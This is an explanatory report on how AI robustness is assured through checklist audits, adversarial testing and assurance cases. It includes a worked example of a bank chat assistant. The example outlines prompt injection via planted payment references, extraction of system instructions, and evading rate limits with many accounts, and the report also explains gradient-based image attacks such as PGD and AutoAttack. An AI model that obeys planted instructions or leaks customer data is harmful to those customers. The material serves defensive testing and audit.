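# Assuring the robustness of AI systems: checklist audits, adversarial testing and assurance cases

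## What does it mean to assure an AI system's robustness?

Robustness is a system's ability to maintain a stated level of acceptable behaviour when its inputs or operating conditions change. A program that recognises road signs in sunshine may fail in fog or when a sign has stickers on it, and a buyer or regulator will want to know how likely such failures are before the program steers a car. Assurance is the work of giving such people justified confidence. For AI systems, assessors commonly check the developer's documents, processes and controls against a list of requirements, or testers attack or disturb the system and count the failures.

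The usual definition of robustness is too broad to test a system against. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) traces it to standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC, which define robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". A 2022 draft replaced "ability" with "degree", which makes robustness something to measure, but left the circumstances unlimited. No tester can cover every circumstance, and presumably every real system fails in some of them, so no system is robust if the definition is taken literally.

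### Robustness of what, to what, and by what threshold

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, begin with the common intuition that a model is robust when small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. They conclude that which input changes matter, which output matters and how small the changes must be all depend on what the system is for and where it runs. A system that counts as robust in one setting may therefore not count as robust in another.

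They propose splitting the question. "Robustness of what" refers to the aspect of performance that has to stay stable. For a filter that picks out videos safe for children, that aspect is precision, the share of admitted videos that are harmless, since wrongly excluding a good video does little harm. A shop that watches for thieves on camera may care more about recall, the share of actual thieves that the system catches, and accept false alarms. The choice matters because a disturbance can leave the video filter's overall accuracy almost unchanged and still do serious damage, if the few new errors are all harmful videos that get through.

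"Robustness to what" refers to the changes the system must withstand. Tamponi and colleagues regard an instruction such as "robust to dissimilar inputs" as too vague to use, because a model may cope well with unfamiliar data from its own field and fail completely on data from an unrelated one. Makers of self-driving cars have to consider attackers, but an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may not need to. To set the threshold, the assessor measures performance under ordinary conditions and then decides how far it may fall, allowing a smaller drop where errors do more harm, as in clinical decisions.

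Tests of robustness can differ widely, as shown by two studies that Tamponi and colleagues compare, both of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One study ran six kinds of attack, each at three strengths, against a classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on further images from Shenzhen and on an American dataset. Both studies compared the same measure of diagnostic performance before and after the attack or the change of dataset, and both could fairly be described as testing "robustness". But a hospital buying the tuberculosis classifier could not tell from its American results how it would perform on images that someone had tampered with.

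### Deliberate attack and natural change

Researchers across the field distinguish adversarial robustness from natural robustness. Adversarial robustness concerns changes that somebody makes on purpose to cause a failure, while natural robustness concerns changes that arise by themselves, such as noise, blur, bad weather, or a shift between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

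An adversarial example is an input an attacker has crafted to make a model give a wrong answer, often through a change too slight for a person to notice. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards institute NIST, the first adversarial examples date from 2004 and targeted spam filters, and researchers discovered in 2013 that such examples also defeat deep neural networks for images. Researchers have since made adversarial examples in the physical world, for instance with black and white stickers that mislead a road sign classifier.

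The change an attacker makes to an input doesn't have to be small, though image research conventionally assumes it is. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware, whose author can rewrite the program as heavily as they like, provided it still does its damage and gets past the detector. Much the same is true of a chatbot, whose attacker writes the entire message.

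Natural and adversarial robustness require different tests. To estimate how a model copes with ordinary variation, a tester can draw a few hundred or thousand cases and average the results. This average reveals little about rare failures. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails at random once in a billion times. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of producing even one failure in the second system. An attacker will search for such a failure rather than draw cases at random, so a tester who plays the attacker searches for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues consider a determined search that finds nothing to be strong evidence that unforeseen chance events will not cause the failure either.

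That inference extends only to the kinds of change the searcher was able to make. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, stress that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to every other type. For example, a classifier that still labels images correctly after any small change to their pixels may fail in fog.

### Claims and threat models

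An assessment needs a robustness claim that states the system, the behaviour that must hold, the attacks or changes it must withstand, and the threshold for passing. One example, from Owotogbe and colleagues, is that an image classifier keeps a specified minimum accuracy when its test images contain random noise of a stated severity. Blur, fog and changes of lighting would each need a separate test.

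Most research on robustness, as Wang and colleagues observe, concerns the trained model, whereas companies deploy a system in which the model is one component among databases, interfaces and ordinary software. A result for the model may not hold for the system, because the surrounding software may block an attack that works on the model alone or introduce a vulnerability that the model alone does not have.

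A claim about attackers also needs a threat model, which sets out assumptions about what attackers know, what they can do and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues also include the attacker's goal, which in a claim of the form given here is to breach the behaviour that must hold. They argue that even researchers with no real attacker in mind need a threat model, because without one a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. The developer can dismiss any successful attack as outside what was meant, or a critic can assume an attacker who rewrites the model's internal parameters at will, which would defeat any system. Critics also have to keep within the stated limits. If a developer claims resistance only to changes of a certain size, an attack that uses larger changes may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

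Researchers distinguish attackers by how much they know. White-box attackers know everything about the model and its defences, while black-box attackers know little or nothing and may only be able to send inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following a principle cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. They allow the defender to hide a specific item, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

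An attacker's computational effort is easy to overlook. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists it with knowledge and constraints as one of the three things that define an attacker's capability. Two attackers with the same knowledge and access may get very different results if one has an afternoon and the other has a data centre.

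An attack success rate means little without its threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing such rates across threat models or attackers' objectives. For example, one rate may measure how often a hidden trigger, planted during training, produces the exact action the attacker wanted, while another may measure how much worse a robot does its task when someone puts a printed patch in its view. Because these rates measure different things, the lower one does not show which system is safer.

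### Tests, audits and assurance cases

A test is an observation of what the system does under set conditions. The tester adds the specified noise to the images, runs the classifier and records the accuracy. The result is a fact about how that version of the system performs on those images with that noise.

An audit is a judgement of evidence against criteria. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, robustness auditors ask whether the available evidence is adequate for the stated claim, and they must make the scope and limits of their answer explicit. The evidence can include test results, logs, monitoring records, documentation and development history. A checklist audit is narrower, since the assessor works through a fixed list of requirements and looks for documents, processes and controls that meet each one. Checklists differ in whether they take account of test results and of how good the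 tests were.

An assurance case is an argument from evidence to a claim. Whoever writes one states the claim, breaks it into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each, and explains why the evidence is enough. A tester may supply parts of the case, and an auditor may examine it. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case.

Testing, auditing and building an assurance case overlap in practice, and people use the terms loosely. Distinguishing them is still useful because they go wrong in different ways. A test can be too weak to reveal a failure. An auditor can accept poor evidence or apply criteria that have little to do with the claim. The conclusion of an assurance case may not follow from its evidence, even when that evidence is sound.

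### The bank's assistant

Suppose a bank offers its customers a chat assistant built on a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The model answers customers' questions and can call a function that looks up accounts. The bank claims that an outsider who can only send messages obtains another customer's data in at most 1 in 1,000 attack attempts.

This is a fairly good robustness claim because it names the system and the behaviour that must hold, and sets a threshold. In Vassilev and colleagues' terms, the attacker's goal is a privacy compromise and their capability is query access, meaning they can submit messages and read the replies. The outsider may hold an account at the bank but has no other way in. The claim therefore doesn't cover a bribed employee, or an attacker who plants instructions in material the assistant will later read, such as the reference line of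 a payment to the victim. Vassilev and colleagues treat control over such material as a separate capability, so a bank worried about it would need a further claim.

The bank has still not stated what the attacker knows. A secret is permissible only if nobody can extract it by querying the system. The written instructions the bank gives the model fail this condition because attackers have techniques for extracting such instructions through conversation, so a cautious bank would assume that the attacker has read them. The claim also does not define an attempt, which could be a single message or a long conversation, or limit how many attempts one person may make. At a success rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, somebody who makes 5,000 attempts can expect about five successes.

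Documents can support some parts of this claim. Release records can establish which model, instructions and lookup function the bank is running, and so what "the system" is. If the bank rents its language model from a supplier, the contract may specify whether the supplier can change it without notice, which no attack on today's version will reveal. Practitioners seem to take this seriously. Owotogbe and colleagues presented 43 requirements for robustness audits to 128 practitioners, and the one requirement the researchers added in response concerned external components and suppliers. Permission records and network diagrams can help check whether the words "can only send messages" are accurate. The choice of threshold also needs a written justification, since a test may show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 but cannot show that 1 in 1,000 is good enough for the bank's customers.

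How well documents can support the central part of the claim, that the attacker does not get the data, depends on the design. Suppose the lookup function takes the customer's identity from the login and refuses access to every other account, whatever the model requests. The design documents and source code then give a strong reason to expect few leaks by that route, because nothing written in a message can change the login. A test would still be useful to check that the running software matches the design.

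Now suppose that the model itself determines, from the conversation, whose account to open. The bank can show an assessor the instruction that forbids the model to disclose other customers' data, and the minutes of the meeting that approved it. But Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of such applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The attacker's message arrives in the same stream of text as the bank's instruction. The minutes don't show which of the two the model will follow, so somebody has to attack the assistant to find out.

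The same is true of the figure of 1 in 1,000. A policy can set it as a target, but only counting attempted attacks gives evidence of whether this assistant meets it, and only for the kinds of attack the testers thought to try. The bank will therefore have a folder of documents and a table of test results, each relevant to only some parts of its claim. For this claim and others like it, the question is which evidence can support which part.

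## What does a checklist audit examine, and what does it miss?

A checklist audit starts from a folder much like the bank's. The assessor checks it against the list and asks for whatever is missing. Assessors may also interview staff or watch the system run, but the list determines what they look for.

### From scope to certificate

The bank and the assessor first agree on a scope, which might include the language model, its written instructions, the account lookup function and the login system, or only the model. The assessor will not report a fault in a component outside the scope, however long the checklist is, so anyone relying on an audit should read the scope statement first.

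Some checklists let users narrow the scope further by rating risks. The AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, is a long questionnaire on fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Users rate how much harm a failure in each area could do, then look closely at the areas that matter. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, applied it to an art installation whose film changes with the viewer's facial expression. They rated safety and security as low risk, because a malfunction could injure nobody and would cost little, and examined reliability and fairness in detail. That seems reasonable for an art installation, but a bank that gave security the same rating would shorten its audit and make it much less useful.

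The requirements may come from a law, a standard, a published catalogue or the organisation's own policy. *Checklist for AI Auditing* sets out a list that Galdon Clavell submitted in 2023 to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The views in it are hers and not necessarily the Board's. Under her checklist, the auditor starts with a model card, which summarises a model's purpose, data and performance. The auditor then draws a system map, which places the model within the surrounding technology and the decisions people make with it, and next looks for points where bias can enter and tests for it. An optional adversarial audit comes last.

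For each item, the assessor asks for evidence. The assessor can answer some of Galdon Clavell's questions by looking at a file, such as whether the documentation gives a component's name, version and date of creation, or whether a digital signature protects the code. Others need judgement, such as whether the chosen model is simple and intelligible enough given the accuracy required. She also provides a table for recording whether documents such as data-sharing agreements are available, unavailable or not applicable, with a justification for anything unavailable. A bank could fill the "available" column with links to outdated or incorrect documents, so the assessor has to open them to check.

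The assessor then records a finding for each item. Certifiers commonly class nonconformities as minor or major, and withhold the certificate until the organisation has corrected the major ones. Suppose the assessor finds that three former contractors can still edit the assistant's instructions. The bank removes their access, works out why nobody did so when they left, and changes its leaving procedure. Owotogbe and colleagues would have the auditor test again after such a correction, in this case by trying the old passwords.

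At the end, the assessor issues a certificate or a report. A buyer learns little more from a certificate than that the organisation passed. A report can be far more informative if, as Owotogbe and colleagues advise, it identifies the system, model, data and test conditions its conclusion covers, and the unresolved problems.

### A control can exist and still not work

Suppose one checklist item calls for a limit on how many messages a customer can send the assistant. An assessor can check whether the limit exists, whether it is well designed, and whether it works in operation.

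An assessor can confirm that a rate limit exists by finding it in a configuration file. To judge its design, the assessor has to consider how an attacker could get around it. A limit of 200 messages an hour per account does little against someone with fifty accounts, who can send 10,000 messages an hour. To check that the limit works in practice, the assessor can search the logs for customers it cut off, or try to exceed it.

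Auditors in other fields already distinguish between whether a control exists, whether it is well designed and whether it works in practice. Under SOC 2, an American scheme for auditing companies that provide services such as cloud storage, a Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked effectively over a period of months. Checking that a control exists takes the least work, which is presumably why so many checklist items go no further.

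Owotogbe and colleagues asked practitioners to rate 43 proposed audit requirements. One, in its short form, was that audits should apply training-time measures against failures, such as adversarial training, in which developers include adversarial examples in the training data. It received the second-lowest support, with 73% of respondents agreeing. One respondent warned against "a conflation of auditing with engineering", and others pointed out that having such a measure does not establish robustness. In the final version, the auditor assesses whether the measure improves robustness under the conditions examined.

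### The European list and the bank's assistant

The best-known European checklist of this kind is the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), published in 2020 by an expert group that the European Commission appointed. Organisations use it to assess themselves under seven headings, one of which is technical robustness and safety. The group's 2019 ethics guidelines included an earlier version, and PANELFIT's *Checklist*, from an EU-funded project on data protection, adapts the robustness items from those guidelines. The adapted items refer to "the controller", a legal term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data, which here is the bank.

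One checklist item is whether the bank has assessed the kinds of attack that could succeed against its system. The bank can satisfy it with notes from a two-hour workshop. An assessor who only confirms that the workshop took place will tick the box whether or not the participants considered instructions planted in payment references.

Another item is that the bank has verified "how the system behaves in unexpected situations and environments". The bank can't honestly claim this without running the assistant, so the item requires a test. But it doesn't specify how many attempts the testers should make or how skilled they should be. The bank could tick this item after a developer types in ten odd questions one afternoon, or after a specialist firm attacks the assistant for a month.

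The items on fallback plans are more useful to the bank. PANELFIT's list includes setting thresholds that trigger these plans and testing them. The bank might decide to disable the lookup function and send customers to human staff after two confirmed leaks in one day. A tester who attacks the assistant can estimate how often it leaks, but won't learn whether anyone on duty outside office hours has the authority to switch it off.

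The list sets no maximum leak rate. The bank could truthfully tick every item under resilience to attack and still run an assistant that leaks in 1 attempt out of 50. The expert group was writing for hospitals, farms and banks alike and could hardly have chosen one failure rate for all of them, so the bank has to supply the figure of 1 in 1,000 itself.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

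Many buyers would rather see a certificate from an outside body than a self-assessment. An outside body can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes by which an organisation governs its AI. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, stress that it is not a technical specification for individual AI systems.

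To obtain the certificate, the bank would have to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. It must also justify leaving out any of the controls listed in the standard. Some of these cover testing and require the bank to define how it verifies its systems, but the standard does not specify which attacks to run or how many may succeed. Certifiers also work by sampling, so an auditor might check the bank's processes using the fraud detector's records and never open the chat assistant's.

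A certificate can therefore be good evidence that the bank assigns people to manage its AI systems and follows up on known problems, but it is weak evidence about how often this assistant leaks information.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, including what auditors need to know about the technology and how certifiers should plan audit time. An auditor who understands language models is more likely to notice that the bank's testing procedure is weak. However, the certifier is still judging the management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 does not require it to test the assistant by attacking it. The bank also pays the certifier, which raises a separate question about the certifier's independence.

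### The case for checklists

The strongest argument for checklists is that they cover problems adversarial testing does not reveal. Testers who send messages to the assistant will not discover that the bank has no right to use some of its training data, that nobody has rehearsed the response to a leak, or that two departments each believe the other is responsible for the lookup function. Any of these problems could do as much damage as a successful attack, and an auditor who asked for the relevant document would probably find it within a day.

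A list also protects against forgetting. Experts tend to concentrate on the part of a problem they know best, and even people who compile lists leave things out. For example, Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 studies without identifying a requirement on suppliers. After two survey respondents raised it, the researchers found support for it in those same studies and added it to their list. An auditor who has never thought about suppliers will now ask about them.

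Checklists usually take less work than a serious attempt to attack the system, though Autischer and colleagues found the Fraunhofer catalogue cumbersome and time-consuming even for a small, well-documented program. Checklists also let a buyer ask two suppliers the same questions and compare their answers.

Working through a checklist sometimes leads assessors to run a test they might not otherwise have run. Autischer and colleagues could not complete the catalogue's fairness section because the images used to train the facial expression system carried no information about age, race or gender. They added labels and measured accuracy for each group. Their improved system was right more than 68% of the time for people under 70 but only 46% for people over 70.

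Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 records to select the 74 studies they reviewed, and they list 44 requirements for auditing robustness. Sixteen concern people and governance, 23 concern the audit's activities and evidence, and five concern qualities of the auditing process, such as its cost. One requires the auditor to test the model with adversarial examples, stress cases and shifted data. Others cover where the data came from, what access the auditor needs, who may override or stop the system, what the logs must record, and when to repeat the assessment. If a lack of money or time forces the auditor to run fewer tests, the auditor must narrow the conclusion accordingly.

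In the survey, 81% of the 5,504 ratings were favourable, and no requirement fell below 72%. Most respondents were not experienced auditors. About 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. Requirements such as checking data quality are also easy to agree with, and Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that such desirable aims may attract favourable answers. More importantly, they note that nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits. The survey therefore shows that practitioners find them sensible, but not whether using them makes audits better.

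### What testing revealed about the emotion recogniser

The Fraunhofer trials allow a direct, though very small, comparison between reading about a system and running it. In the 2025 trial, Autischer and colleagues worked from articles, code and published results, because nobody was developing the software any longer. They judged that on reliability the system "performs well enough within its defined scope", but that its documentation and robustness testing were incomplete, and they did not certify it. The questionnaire helped them notice that tests were missing, but they could not use it to find out what the results of those tests would be.

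For the 2026 trial, they rebuilt the model and ran it. The model sorts faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and it classified about 54% of the validation images correctly, roughly twice what guessing would achieve. It also gives each emotion a score, which serves as its confidence in that answer. Its confidence was only about 27%, while scoring all four emotions equally would give each 25%. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its scores, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four options. The model was scoring the four emotions almost equally for nearly every image, and the documented accuracy did not show this.

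Autischer and colleagues conclude that such a model is not dependable, but that depends on how people use it. An installation that simply acts on the highest-scoring emotion would still be right about 54% of the time, despite the model's low confidence. If the system were meant to hold back whenever its confidence was low, it would always hold back, because its confidence was never high.

The rebuilt model may also differ from the original. The 2025 paper lists 15,640 trainable parameters, the numbers a model learns, while the 2026 paper gives about 1,700 for the rebuild. The researchers treat the two models as equivalent for their purposes, but the original was not necessarily as undecided. The trial does establish that an accuracy figure can be correct and still leave out a property that matters.

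The researchers still had to use judgement after running the system. The improved model reached 68% accuracy against a required minimum of 60%, and its confidence rose to 79%, which they counted as a gain in reliability. If 79% is an average over the test images, the model had gone from far too unsure to somewhat too sure, since it was still wrong about a third of the time. On blurred images its accuracy fell to 55%, below the minimum, but the researchers accepted this because whoever runs the installation can control the blur. They then passed the system for reliability and fairness. As in any self-certification, the people who built the model also decided which exceptions to allow and awarded the pass. They note that an independent assessor would provide additional validation.

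### A line-by-line reading of three frameworks

A checklist may be inadequate even if an assessor applies it perfectly. Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, examined three documents for such flaws: ALTAI, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. Five researchers read each one line by line, looking for any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. Agreement between them was high. Four industry practitioners then reviewed a selection of the findings, mainly the more serious ones, and the researchers kept a finding only if at least three of the four accepted it.

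They ended with 136 concerns, of which 78 were in the NIST framework, 30 in the UK toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. When the causes they give for each document are added up, 60 concerns come from processes that the text does not define well enough to carry out securely, 33 from ambiguous wording, 31 from weaknesses in data protection, and 12 from controls that nobody could enforce as written. For example, the NIST framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them and to regular tracking without giving a frequency. Two companies could interpret these phrases differently and both believe they comply.

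The examples are more persuasive than the scores. Madhavan and colleagues devised four measures, including a "compliance-security gap", which they put at 69% for NIST, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the UK toolkit. They describe this as the share of high-risk concerns that compliance leaves unaddressed. However, their formula divides the number of concerns they rated high or extremely high by the total number they found. The result therefore reflects how severe they judged their own findings to be, not how many attacks would succeed against an organisation that complies.

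The figures are also inconsistent. Applying the formula to the ratings in the paper's discussion of each document gives about 63% for NIST, 61% for ALTAI and 63% for the UK toolkit, which removes most of the difference between them. The published scores may use a different cut-off for "high", but elsewhere the paper puts the NIST gap at 56%. Its summary of concerns by severity also swaps the entries for ALTAI and NIST. These inconsistencies don't undermine the observation that the wording is vague, but they make the percentages too unreliable for a buyer to use in choosing between frameworks.

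The study also does not show that vague wording led to a security breach. Madhavan and colleagues illustrate the dangers with real incidents, including Microsoft's offensive chatbot Tay in 2016 and a data leak from the internet company Cloudflare in 2017, but both happened before any of the three documents existed. They also acknowledge that neither ALTAI nor the UK toolkit was meant to be a security standard. They chiefly criticise organisations that treat them as one, and the vague phrases are a real problem when the documents are used that way.

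### Surgery and breast implants

Evidence about what happens after people adopt a checklist is easier to find outside AI. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied a 19-item list that surgical teams go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They followed 3,733 patients in eight hospitals around the world before the hospitals introduced the list and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

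Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted one. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a reduction in deaths of up to about a fifth, so the checklists may have helped a little, but they are hard to reconcile with a reduction close to the halving in the earlier study.

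Several explanations are possible. The eight hospitals had introduced the list with training and close attention from researchers, and some had more room for improvement. Neither study had a randomised comparison group, so other changes could have affected both. Many commentators suspected that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Hospitals there reported using the list in more than nine out of ten operations, but the reported figure would be just as high if staff had only ticked the boxes.

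The lesson for AI is that a high rate of reported compliance shows little about results, so somebody has to measure the results separately. Beyond that, the comparison with surgery is limited. A surgical team uses its checklist during the work, in time to prevent a mistake, whereas an AI auditor usually arrives after the developers have made most of their decisions. An attacker, unlike a germ, might study the checklist for gaps. Hospitals can also count deaths fairly reliably, while a bank may never hear about a successful leak.

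The scandal over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) is a closer parallel for a buyer looking at an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone unapproved for medical use. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system under EU law. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures, and by then hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

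In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice recorded that the certifier had made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It had never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. The Court held that the law then in force gave certifiers no general duty to visit unannounced, inspect records or examine devices, although they did have to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. A certifier could therefore follow the written rules for ten years without finding out what was inside the product.

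An auditor of an AI management system faces the same difficulty, because approving how a company works is different from examining what it makes. But PIP's managers knew what they were putting in the implants and hid it, whereas the bank may be entirely honest and still not know how its assistant responds to an attack. An auditor who asked for PIP's purchase records could have discovered the silicone. Reading the bank's files more suspiciously would not help, because they contain no record of what its assistant does under an attack that nobody has tried.

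### Would a better list solve the problem?

Defenders of checklists can fairly reply that these are examples of poor lists, or of people using lists badly. NIST could define its terms, Fraunhofer could add an item on whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and surgical teams can have the conversations as well as tick the boxes. The EU improved its list after PIP. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires certifiers of higher-risk products to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of what they make.

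The reply is right about anything that the organisation has written down or could look up. If an audit misses an expired supplier contract or a contractor's forgotten password, the remedy is a more precise checklist item and an assessor who checks it properly. Adding a frequency, a definition or the name of a responsible person would resolve many of the concerns that Madhavan and colleagues raise.

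The reply is less convincing when the question is how a system behaves. Suppose the bank improves PANELFIT's item on unexpected situations by requiring testers who have read the assistant's instructions to make a stated number of attempts by stated methods. The assistant passes if no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts obtains another customer's data. This item is much better, but the assessor can't tick it until someone has attacked the assistant. The EU's remedy for PIP also included testing the implants. In both cases the better list works because it includes a test, so the tick is unreliable if the testers are unskilled or use outdated methods.

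More precise checklist items also become outdated sooner. A list that names particular attacks is easy to check, but developers can prepare for those attacks and neglect others, and anyone planning a new attack can read the list too. A general instruction to test against relevant threats stays current for longer, but the developer with ten odd questions can satisfy it. Owotogbe and colleagues' respondents wanted common measures and terms but did not want all auditors to use the same tools, which seems a sensible compromise. The auditor must still judge whether the testing was good enough, and a ticked box does not show how sound that judgement was.

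Researchers could find out how much a good list improves that decision. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest having several auditors assess the same system, some with the paper's requirements and some without, and comparing the evidence they request, the tests they select and the conclusions they reach. For the bank's customers, it would be even more useful to know whether assistants that pass such audits leak less often than those that fail.

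## How is robustness measured?

To learn whether audited assistants leak less often than others, testers have to attack both and count the leaks. Researchers developed many of these methods on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, because it is easy to measure how much a picture has changed and to tell whether the answer is wrong. These are harder to judge with a chat assistant, so testers have had to adapt the methods or find others.

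### Searching for the worst image

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 255. Before attacking a classifier, the tester sets a bound on how much each value may change. A common choice is 8, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Researchers write this as 8/255 and call it an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") bound, meaning it limits the largest change to any single value.

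Even a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and nobody can try every permitted combination. The tester instead searches for the picture with the highest loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct category. It is about 0.05 when p is 95% and 2.3 when p is 10%. In symbols, the tester wants

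max L(g(z), y) over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the original image, z the altered one, y the correct category, g the classifier, L the loss and ε the bound.

A tester with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each colour value whether raising it would raise the loss, and how steeply. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, then moves any value that has crossed the bound back to it. With a bound of 8 and a step of 2, a value that started at 100 and has reached 107 goes to 109 and then back to 108. The search repeats this perhaps a hundred times. If the classifier gives a wrong answer at any point, the tester has found an adversarial example. Otherwise the image counts as robust, although a better search might have found one.

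Suppose the tester does this for 100 images, and the classifier gets 90 right before the attack and 55 after it. Its robust accuracy is 55%. The attack overturned 35 of the 90 correct answers, so its success rate is 39%. To work out the robust accuracy from the success rate, a reader also needs to know the accuracy before the attack.

### Why researchers standardised the attack

Robust accuracy depends on how well the tester searches for adversarial examples, and until 2020 research teams mostly chose and tuned the attacks used to test their own defences. Croce and Hein (2020) set out to remove that choice in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They identified two common reasons why projected gradient descent (PGD) misses adversarial examples.

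One weakness of the standard PGD attack is its fixed step size. Large steps explore widely but can jump over a good solution, while small ones get stuck near the starting point. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.

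The other is the cross-entropy loss. A classifier computes a raw score for each category and turns the scores into probabilities. Say the three highest scores are 8, 5 and 2, with the correct category on top. If the developer multiplies every score by 100, the classifier gives the same answers, but its probability for the top category is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving the search no direction to follow. Croce and Hein replaced this loss with a ratio. For a correctly classified image, it is minus the gap between the first and second scores, divided by the gap between the first and third. Here that is −3/6, or −0.5, and multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change it.

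The AutoAttack test suite combines four attacks and uses the same settings for every classifier. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, each with a different loss. The third looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the classifier's answer, and the fourth is a black-box attack that uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

Using different kinds of attack matters because they succeed on different images. When Croce and Hein tested one defence against four attacks separately, its robust accuracy was 40%, 32%, 79% and 20%. Against all four together it was 18.5%, compared with the 52.4% its developers had reported.

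Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. For 48 of them, it produced a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining classifier, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from an attack that used far more computation. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, because an attack designed for a particular defence may lower its accuracy further.

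RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how the leaderboard lists AutoAttack's result for each defence beside the best known estimate. Readers can therefore see where another attack has been more effective. The track with the most entries uses the 8/255 bound on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and lorries.

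*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust of the 98 models in that track classifies 93.6% of the unaltered test images correctly, and 75.28% after AutoAttack. The attack therefore overturns about one correct answer in five. The best result in Croce and Hein's own CIFAR-10 tests at the same bound was 59.5%, so defences have improved considerably since 2020. The average robust accuracy across the track is 53%.

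Bunzel mainly examines how much accuracy on unaltered images is lost in gaining this robustness. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right, about six points more than the most robust one. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points, against 12 points when he compared them all with the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the gap between models of matching design was 17.5 points. A buyer who expects few attackers might reasonably decide that the robustness isn't worth the lost accuracy.

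### Proving that no attack exists

A failed attack doesn't rule out that a better one would work. According to Wang and colleagues, attacks give an upper bound on robustness, and formal verification, which tries to prove that no adversarial example exists, gives a lower bound. The two bounds are sometimes close. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack on a classifier of handwritten digits whose developers had also produced proofs of its robustness. The classifier's robust accuracy under attack was 93.96%, and the proofs covered 93.32% of the 10,000 test images, which left 64 images with neither a successful attack nor a proof.

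A program can verify a neural network by calculating a range for each unit's output that holds for every permitted input. For example, a unit might compute twice its first input minus its second. If the first input is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second is between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The program repeats this calculation layer by layer until it has a range for each category's score. If the lowest possible score for the correct category is above the highest possible score for every other category, no permitted change to the input can alter the answer.

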